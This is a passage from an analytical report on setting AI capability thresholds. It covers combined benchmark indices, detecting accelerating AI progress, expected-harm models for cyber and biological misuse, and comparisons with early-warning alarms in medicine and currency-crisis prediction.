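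A correlation of 0.79 across a leaderboard also overstates how redundant two tests are for a threshold decision, because leaderboards mix old and new models, and the new ones tend to be better at everything. The 0.8 in the earlier table is the correlation among models on the same side of the threshold. In the two-curve model, two indicators that are uncorrelated on either side of it would still have a correlation of 0.36 across an even mix of safe and dangerous models.

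Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The general factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the data are also consistent with no fall. Zhu also reports that Kearns adjusted an older leaderboard for model size and found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. At that correlation, averaging two indicators would reduce misses from 41% to 32%. A second indicator may therefore reduce misses more than the raw correlations suggest, but less than an independent indicator would.

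### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

If one general factor explains most scores, a developer can try to measure it directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 38 benchmarks and 179 models. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. The expected score is

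score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and α of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Only 1,324 scores were available, under a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because its links would be weak. They set the difficulty of one old benchmark to zero because the scale would otherwise have no fixed starting point.

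The resulting index doesn't saturate as long as some of its benchmarks remain hard, which solves one of the main problems with single tests. Among the most capable models, the index rose by about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases.

The index also has weights, though nobody chose them with safety in mind. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Only one of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, mainly tests hacking, and most models scored low on it. None is specifically about biological weapons. The index is therefore a poor substitute for a weapons or cyber test, but it suits a threshold for the overall pace of progress.

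### Detecting a speed-up

To detect a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines, joined at an automatically chosen breakpoint, to the capabilities of the leading models over time. They flag an acceleration if the second line is more than twice as steep as the first.

They tested the method on simulated data, where they had set the true pace themselves and so could count the method's errors. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Increasing the noise eightfold, from half the moderate level to four times that level, made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if one company automated its research before the others.

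When nothing had changed, the method still flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method always detects a doubling. An alarm would then raise the probability to only 23%. Ho and colleagues call their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend it only for finding possible accelerations to investigate.

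The both-required rule could help here. If a second, independent signal had a 10% false-alarm rate, requiring both would reduce false alarms from 38% to 3.8%. METR's time horizons are not independent of the index, which explains 85% of the variation in them (on a logarithmic scale), so an unusually strong group of models would probably push both up. A company's internal records of how much research its models do would overlap less with the index.

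On real data, the method found a breakpoint in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase, just below the cut-off of 2. Including data from before 2023 lowered the increase to about 1.7-fold. The method is wrong often enough on simulated data that narrowly missing the cut-off does not justify treating the result as an all-clear.

A result of 2.05 also would not have shown that AI systems had begun to speed up their own development. Ho and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came into wide use soon afterwards. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also attributes much of the improvement of the past two years to reasoning. A detector of this kind can correctly identify faster progress and still give a false alarm about automated research.

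### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues compare the three companies' definitions of this threshold, all of which depend partly on the pace of progress. Anthropic's refers to doubling the rate of progress, which means making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. OpenAI's describes achieving a generational improvement, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without giving a number.

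Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, namely progress at no less than five times the trend speed for at least three months. They derive it by comparing the extra progress each definition implies. A year at double the trend speed produces one extra year of progress. At five times the trend speed, a company gains four extra months every month, so three months also produce one extra year.

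The two rules would still raise alarms in different cases. A company whose pace doubled and stayed there would meet Anthropic's definition after a year, if automation were plausibly responsible, but would never trigger the fivefold rule. The comparison also assumes that the pace in 2024 matched that of earlier years, but Ho and colleagues found that it nearly doubled during 2024. Five times the trend would be about 1.8 index units a year using the slope before that break, or 3.4 using the slope after it.

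Anterola and colleagues apply the rule by comparing a company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier. They divide the gain in index points by the time between the two releases, then divide the result by the baseline rate. The baseline period has to stay fixed, because if it moved, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline rate too and the alarm might never go off.

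Their worked example uses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, and Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Comparison | Gain | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

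Neither comparison reaches five, and the second covers too short a period to count. Mythos Preview would have needed to gain about 30 points over Opus 4.5 to cross the threshold. Both multiples are above two, but they cover a few months rather than the full year in Anthropic's definition.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they read the scores from a chart and that the choice of benchmarks, testing software or computing budget could affect the scores, but they don't model the noise or give error rates for the rule. For a rough estimate of these rates, suppose each index score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure) and the two models are exactly three months apart. The error in the multiple then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, ignoring any error in the baseline. A company at its normal pace would almost never reach five by chance, and one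 at four times its normal pace would do so 7% of the time. But the rule would miss a company at exactly five times its normal pace half the time. Under the same assumptions, a cut-off of two would flag 7% of companies at their normal pace. The cut-off of five thus prevents false alarms mainly by excluding smaller accelerations.

The alarm would also come late. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and its pace suddenly rises to exactly five times the trend. The shortest comparison allowed is then between models released four months apart, and the measured rate reaches five times the trend only when all four months fall after the change. That takes four to six months, depending on when the change came between releases. In five months at the new pace, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in just over two years.

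Anterola and colleagues recognise the delay. They note that researchers achieved the gain in each new model before they could use that model, so progress may be even faster once they can. They treat this as a reason for every company to accept the rule as a minimum, rather than as a defect to correct. They would prefer to date each model from when employees could first use it, because a company could avoid an alarm based on release dates by postponing a release. Those first-use dates are often secret, so outside auditors might have to check them. The proposal has no earlier alert, but a company could add one at, say, two or three times the trend and accept more false alarms from it.

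A measured speed-up may come from more computing power instead of automation. To tell the difference, Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also accelerated and whether spending on computing has jumped. They also argue that faster progress deserves extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it would bring other dangers sooner. On that view, an alarm triggered by a speed-up from reasoning models would correctly warn of risk even if automation had not caused the speed-up.

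In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several imperfect signals, including time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own assessments. They consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains. They want companies, which are best placed to measure this speedup, to develop standard measures they could later share.

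Anthropic already combines signals of this kind, but without a published formula. In July 2026, it judged that Opus 5 was below the threshold, relying on staff experience and the lack of a sustained AI-driven doubling of pace. The critic thezvi notes that Anthropic's capability index supported its view that Opus 5 was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. That agreement is useful evidence of how capable the model is, but not of how much of the progress came from automation. The fivefold rule counts only progress that has already happened, so it could not have produced Anthropic's November alarm, which was based on models Anthropic expected to build.

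### Skills that vanish in an average

Combining indicators can hide an increase in the ability that a threshold is meant to detect. If a model's virology score rises from 20% to 80% while nine other scores stay the same, the average of the ten rises by only six percentage points.

Suppose the ten tests are independent, the overall false alarm rate is 10%, and a dangerous model differs from a safe one on only one test, with a separation of 3. That test alone would miss 4% of such models. The average of all ten would miss 63%, because the other nine tests add noise but no information. Raising an alarm when any one of the ten tests crosses its own threshold would miss 22%. If the dangerous model instead differs on all ten tests, with a separation of 1.5 on each, averaging works better, missing almost none while separate alarms miss about 10%.

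A developer that doesn't know which kind of danger to expect can use both the average and the ten separate tests. If it allows 5% false alarms for the average and another 5% for the separate tests combined, it will miss fewer than a third of the models with one dangerous skill and almost none of those that are dangerous in every skill.

Real models have uneven skills. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models. Yet HumanEval, a programming test among the five, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test that was not among them. The low correlation could be partly due to the small number of models or to scores bunching near the top of a test. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in particular companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than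 its place on the index predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at recognising places from images. Because programming is closely related to hacking, an alarm based on the index alone would come too late for a company whose models are unusually good at programming.

Alarms from a combined index are also harder to inspect. When a single test raises the alarm, reviewers can read the questions and the model's answers and judge whether the result makes sense. An index can cross its cut-off because of small gains on dozens of benchmarks, none of them alarming by itself. A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, since adding a benchmark leads to new estimates for every model on the scale. Anthropic builds its version from different benchmarks than Epoch AI does, so an outsider can't check Anthropic's scores against the public ones.

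Selective testing is another possible problem, because companies may train for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies had reported with benchmarks they had not. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to less than three months of normal progress, and the difference could have been chance. But even a small bias could matter for a rule that measures progress over three months, if the bias were larger for the newer model than for the older one.

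A company can make a combined alarm easier to check by fixing the list of benchmarks and their weights before testing, and by publishing every individual score along with the total. If it later adds a benchmark, it can calculate the total both with and without it for a while, so that reviewers can see whether a change in the total comes from the model or from the new benchmark.

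## Estimating expected harm from capability scores

A general capability index can rise as easily from gains in mathematics as from gains in hacking. An expected-harm model, the other kind of combined model, weights each skill by how much it would add to the damage. It converts test results into an estimate of the harm people would do with an AI model, measured, for example, in dollars of damage per year. The developer sets the cut-off on that estimate, so the threshold is a level of risk rather than a level of ability.

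### From a scenario to an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for building a risk model. Analysts first choose a scenario, which specifies who attacks whom and how. Standard lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, so the analysts keep a few that are plausible and representative of past attacks.

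They then break the scenario into parts that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at each stage, and the damage from each success. Third, they estimate these parts for a world without AI, using incident reports and past cases. An outside expert reviews the figures. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

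Fourth, they match each part of the attack with an indicator, which should be unsaturated, accepted by other researchers and relevant to that part. They mostly use benchmarks, because uplift trials are expensive and each trial's results apply to one AI model that is soon out of date.

In the fifth step, experts suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely an attacker using that model would be to succeed at the stage in question. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve for converting any later model's score into a probability of success. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses them with the others and then revises them. The organisers combine the revised answers mathematically without pushing for agreement. A single scenario can take the experts up to a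 month of part-time work.

Finally, a computer draws a value for each part from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

### How errors multiply

Anterola and colleagues write the calculation as a formula. For each type of attack, expected harm is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. They subtract the harm without AI (marked 0) from the harm with it (marked 1), add up the differences over all types of attack, and multiply by a factor *s* for the form of release:

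additional harm = *s* × Σ(*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

Public access through the company's servers has an *s* of 1. Restricting access to vetted customers lowers *s*, and publishing the weights raises it. If an attack has several stages, *P* is the product of the stage probabilities, each conditional on success at the earlier stages.

Here is an example with one type of attack. All its numbers are invented.

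| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Stage 1: getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Stage 2: reaching important computers | 50% | 60% |
| Stage 3: avoiding detection | 25% | 40% |
| Stage 4: collecting a ransom | 40% | 50% |
| All four stages | 2% | 6% |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $450 million |

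With public access, the AI model adds $350 million a year in expected harm. If the cut-off is $400 million, this does not trigger an alarm. Publishing the weights, with an *s* of 2, would raise the added harm to $700 million a year and trigger an alarm.

If the experts are wrong about avoiding detection, and the true figure with AI is 80% instead of 40%, the additional harm is $800 million and the developer has missed an alarm. If the true figure is 20%, the additional harm is $125 million. Halving the probability from 40% to 20% halves the total harm but cuts the additional harm by nearly two-thirds, because the baseline stays the same.

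Small errors in the stage probabilities also compound. If the true probability at every stage with AI is a fifth higher than the estimate, the true chance of completing all four stages is 12%, twice the estimate, and the additional harm is $833 million. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, and the estimated chance of completing all four stages would typically be off by about 40%. But one expert's errors are often in the same direction, so Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each simulated run from the same expert.

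The developer still has to choose which result of the simulation to compare with the cut-off. If 20%, 40% and 80% are equally likely for the detection stage, the middle result is $350 million, below the cut-off, while the average is $425 million, above it. "Expected harm" means the average, but a developer could also set a limit on the chance of harm exceeding some amount.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations probably understate rare, enormous losses, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome. The simulations also ignore some connections between the parts, such as the likelihood that more criminals would attempt an attack that had become easier. If testers elicit an AI model's abilities poorly, the estimates for every stage will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of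 uncertainty if the simulations included it.

### How much experts disagree

Converting a benchmark score into a probability depends entirely on expert judgment. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in a two-hour workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The workshop covered one stage of an attack, the stage where a criminal group creates malicious software and installs it at a large company. The researchers told the experts that a group without AI succeeds 25% of the time. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

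Seven experts completed the workshop in two groups. The organisers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left three in one group and two in the other. The table shows the average final estimates of those five, calculated from their published answers.

| Hardest exercise the AI model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
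| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

With a cut-off at 50%, Group A would raise the alarm at the four-hour exercise and Group B would never raise it. For the hardest exercise, Group A expects AI to add 47 percentage points to the success rate and Group B expects 13. If the rest of the calculation were the same, Group A's estimate of the additional harm would be more than three times Group B's.

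Both groups of experts had the same information about the exercises. Group A thought that an AI model able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real attacks are much messier than self-contained exercises. More exercises of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, but an uplift trial with realistic attacks might.

Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates, because the members had talked to each other. On the four-hour exercise, one member of Group A raised their answer from 40% to 55% after the discussion, close to the other two members' 60%.

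A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine attack scenarios. The nine experts who gave estimates for one of the scenarios disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI models, where a threshold decision is most likely to depend on them.

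Because so few people know both AI and cybercrime, the study also used a language model to simulate experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those from the human experts but often predicted much less uplift in the quantities, and the gap between the two groups' estimates of total risk widened as tasks got harder. If the human experts are right, relying on the simulated ones would lead to more missed alarms. The simulated experts were less uncertain, but that is little reason to trust them, since one language model playing several roles can make the same mistake in all of them.

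Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cybercrime as a whole. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this damage among ten types of attack in five tiers, from mass phishing up to attacks on a whole country's systems. They then estimate how much more damage criminals would do with an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

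| Form of release | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

Apart from the $500 billion, nearly all the inputs are illustrative values chosen by the authors, who warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation. The rows differ because the authors chose different values of *s*, so the table is not evidence that vetting customers works this well.

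They compare these amounts with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident and they apply it to a year's total. The amount for public access exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest baseline. The amount for vetted customers is below $1 billion, but would exceed it if vetting let through a little over three times as much of the risk as they assume.

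A cut-off at $1 billion in additional harm would not distinguish dangerous AI models from safer ones. The main indicator is TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With public access, the estimated additional harm is $67.9 billion at Mythos Preview's success rate, $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's and $49.9 billion at Opus 4.6's. Most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, whose estimates don't depend on the TLO result. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which Anterola and colleagues think is most advanced against these crimes.

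Without the two lowest tiers, the same figures give expected harms of $18.25 billion, $6.25 billion and $0.25 billion, so a $1 billion cut-off would flag the first two AI models and clear the third. A model would reach that cut-off if it completed the TLO attack in about 2.5% of attempts. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds in this way.

But the result depends heavily on the baseline. The corresponding completion rate is 16% if cybercrime does $100 billion of damage a year instead of $500 billion, and 0.8% if it does $1 trillion. By the rule for clean results described earlier, testers would need 18 failed attempts in a row to rule out a rate of 16% and about 350 to rule out 0.8%. The published tests used 10 to 15 attempts for each AI model.

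The success rate is also uncertain. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues use the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved on TLO. When they instead multiply estimates for eight stages from a ransomware study, they get 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. One possible reason is that real companies have defenders, which a simulation may lack.

### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks

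Anterola and colleagues propose requiring every company to strengthen its safeguards once an AI model can complete the whole TLO attack at all, with a budget of 100 million tokens and fixed testing software. They don't base this minimum threshold on the dollar estimate. They chose it because no AI model from before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a company can dispute any particular percentage more easily than the difference between never completing the attack and sometimes completing it.

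To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they specify, a single completion always meets this condition, so the requirement amounts to at least one completion. For example, one completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25%.

Raising an alarm after one success in ten attempts is defensible, since a single genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack. False alarms would come mainly from marking errors or an unrealistically easy simulation. Misses are a bigger problem, because a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Requiring the lower end of the estimated range for the success rate to be above 1% would lead to more misses, because an alarm would then take two successes in ten. A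 model with a true success rate of 10% would be missed 74% of the time.

Had the floor been in force in April 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to act. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on TLO, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels for discovering unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

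### Why there is no biological floor

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties instead of dollars, but conclude that nobody can set a quantitative floor yet. They found no indicator that is unsaturated, has been validated by several organisations, and covers every stage from planning an attack to carrying it out.

| Indicator | Unsaturated | Widely validated | Covers the whole chain |
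|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Not applicable | No | Nearly |
| TLO, for comparison | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The standard is somewhat stricter than the one they applied to cyberattacks, since nobody had independently replicated the TLO results either. But analysts can correct a wrong cyber estimate, because companies and police record thousands of attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no data exist for checking the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm.

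A high score on a knowledge test also has a limited effect on the result. If AI raises the probability of success at the planning stage from 80% to 100%, the probability of completing the whole chain rises by only a quarter, because the later stages are as hard as before. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a future floor to count only uplift at the stages where the main obstacles are physical or require practical skill. For example, it could trigger when the chance of success at least doubles at the simulations' 90th percentile. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates this would need.

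They warn against relying on those obstacles for long, because biological design tools and laboratory automation are reducing them. Attackers may also have several routes through a stage. If each of two independent routes has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so an estimate based on one route would be too low.

### Risk or capability as the trigger

An expected-harm model lets people see where they disagree. In the malware workshop, the two groups' estimates showed that they disagreed about how well exercises represent real attacks, which a debate over whether an AI model was "dangerous" might not have revealed. An expected-harm model also puts differently worded thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's for cyberattacks, on one scale.

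An estimate of expected harm can also take account of safeguards and the form of release. A capability threshold gives the same result whether a company publishes the model's weights or gives access only to fifty vetted customers. Under the illustrative figures of Anterola and colleagues, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold helps a company spend its safety budget consistently and avoid committing to particular safety measures too early, since any measures that keep the risk below the limit are acceptable.

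Capability thresholds are easier to measure and audit than estimates of expected harm. An outside tester with the same simulated network can count how often an AI model completes an attack. An estimate of expected harm depends on dozens of assumptions, and a company that wants a lower figure can adjust any of them. Experts can debate each assumption, but no test will settle most of them before release.

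None of these studies reports a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for an expected-harm model. The checks so far mostly compare one set of estimates with another, and Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to publish predictions before uplift trials and then compare them with the results. Crime data could also help reveal errors. If an expected-harm model predicts ten times as much damage and the data show no such rise, that is a reason to look for a mistake in the model. A match would not prove much, because AI models, defences and criminals' habits all change at once.

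For now, the evidence supports using capability thresholds as triggers and expected-harm models to help decide where to set them. To choose a form of release, however, a company has to judge how much each option reduces the risk. Even a rough model is useful for this if it shows what to measure, such as how many criminals get through identity checks and how often users bypass the filters.

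## Single and combined warnings in medicine and finance

Hospitals and central banks have a set of cases with known outcomes, which AI testing lacks. A hospital soon learns which patients deteriorated, and economists learn within a few years which countries had a crisis. Researchers in both fields have used these outcomes to test alarms that use one indicator and alarms that combine several.

### Alarms on vital signs

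Patients may show signs of decline hours before their heart stops, so many hospitals have a rapid response team that ward staff can call. *Evaluation of the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) in In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2025) describes two kinds of trigger for the call. One is a single abnormal measurement, such as blood pressure or heart rate, and the other is a total score from several measurements. MEWS covers breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Under the similar National Early Warning Score (NEWS), staff call the team at a total of 7 points or more.

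According to the MEWS paper, a combined score should identify deteriorating patients earlier than single signs can. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) claim the opposite in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, reporting that their hospital's practice of calling the team on single signs outperforms NEWS.

The two methods catch different patients. A combined score can flag someone with five slightly abnormal signs, none of which would trigger an alarm alone, while a single-sign alarm can flag someone whose only problem is dangerously fast breathing, which adds at most 3 points to a NEWS score. But Gazmuri and colleagues attribute their result partly to a lower activation threshold, and a lower threshold catches more patients with either method. A fairer comparison would set both systems to produce the same number of alarms. The researchers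 also work at the hospital that runs the single-sign system.

A score that adds up several vital signs can miss most emergencies. In *Laboratory early warning score versus clinical early warning score*, Keil, Hutchinson and Leary (2014) report that only 20% to 35% of patients who had a cardiac arrest at their English hospital trust had triggered the score beforehand. A national review had found warning signs in 75% of such patients. The cut-off may have been too high, or staff may have measured vital signs too rarely.

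A statistical model estimates the weights from past patients instead of using fixed points. Researchers usually summarise its accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random patient who deteriorates higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies by Linnen and colleagues, in which statistical models had an average AUC of 0.80 and added scores had 0.73. Staff had to examine 4.9 patients to find one true case with the statistical models and 7.1 with the added scores, so about 20% and 14% of alarms, respectively, were correct. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* (2021), a wider review, also found that statistical and machine-learning methods did better than scoring tools.

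*MEWS++* compared how well three statistical models and MEWS predicted a move to more intensive care, or death, within six hours, using the records of 96,645 patients at one medical centre. The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It caught 81.6% of these events, with a false-alarm rate of 24.5% and an AUC of 0.85. Its sensitivity was 37% higher than that of MEWS and its specificity 11% higher, so the improvement did not come from moving the cut-off alone.

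At the event rate of 3.4%, however, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. The earlier two-curve examples had the same problem. Their separation of 1.5 was invented but is realistic, since it corresponds to an AUC of 0.86.

### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Good results at one hospital may not hold at another. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found that it had an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, and that 12% of its alarms were correct. These results were worse than earlier reports had suggested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical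 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside tests.

One possible cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often already suspect an infection when they order antibiotics, so an alarm based on that order gives them little new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. For each system, they chose a cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

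| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The same score meant different things in different hospitals, even after each had adjusted the model to its own patients. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off of 37, while Michigan's cut-off of 14 would have given Emory more false alarms than it needed to reach 60%.

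The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it best at MetroHealth. But a smaller share of its alarms were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Per 1,000 visits, staff would get about 54 alarms at MetroHealth, 11 of them correct, and about 189 in Michigan, 25 of them correct.

These figures count one result per visit, but the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also counted each score separately, using the same cut-offs, and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours. By that count, staff would have had to evaluate 69 alarms in Michigan, or 24 at Emory, to find one case. A hospital that knew only the per-visit figures could badly underestimate the work involved.

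The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients with sepsis. Scores from the first hour are unreliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

The second version did better than the first at all four health systems. At the same sensitivity, 13% to 26% of its alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Epic had replaced a regression with fixed weights with a model that combines many decision trees. But it also introduced local adjustment and changed how it defined sepsis, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the more complex method.

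Other sepsis models have similar limits. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) reports that the AUC of one model, TREWS, fell from 0.97 in internal tests to 0.88 in a trial at five hospitals, where about 27% of its alarms were right. In a small pilot of a newer system that adds information extracted by a language model, 32% to 36% of alarms were right, and sensitivity was 68% to 72%.

### A cut-off for each economic indicator

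Economists who predict currency crises began with a separate alarm for each indicator. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo, 1998) proposed monitoring several economic indicators and treating an unusual value of any of them as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, explain how this signals method sets the cut-offs. A month counts as a currency crisis if a weighted average of the currency's fall in value and the country's loss of foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean. Each cut-off is a percentile of an indicator's past values in that country. With a cut-off at the 80th percentile, for example, credit growth gives a signal whenever it is in the highest fifth of the country's past values. Because every country has the same percentile cut-off, the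 growth rate needed for a signal varies between countries.

To choose the percentile, economists try different ones and calculate

ratio of false to correct signals = false-alarm rate / sensitivity

They keep the percentile with the lowest ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the indicator is useless, because it signals as often in calm periods as before crises. A ratio of 0.25 means that a signal multiplies the odds of a crisis by four. With a base rate of 10%, the signal raises the probability of a crisis from 10% to 31%.

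Berg and Pattillo calculated these ratios for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The last column compares the probability of a crisis after a signal with the average probability.

| Indicator | Ratio of false to correct signals | Change in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, compared with its trend | 0.25 | +29 |
| Growth of broad money relative to reserves | 0.39 | +17 |
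| Growth of foreign reserves | 0.44 | +15 |
| Growth of exports | 0.60 | +9 |
| Growth of domestic credit relative to GDP | 0.78 | +4 |
| Growth of imports | 1.16 | −2 |
| Growth of share prices | 1.59 | −6 |

Reinhart and colleagues found 12 useful indicators. When Berg and Pattillo repeated the analysis for the same countries and years, only 8 of the 12 had a ratio below 1. They also couldn't reproduce all the original crisis dates, and found that seemingly small revisions to the data could strongly affect the results.

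Kaminsky later combined the signals into one index, weighting each indicator by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. The real exchange rate gets a weight of 4 and exports about 1.7. The index does not account for correlations between indicators. Kaminsky then estimated the probability of a crisis from how often one had followed each value of the index in the past.

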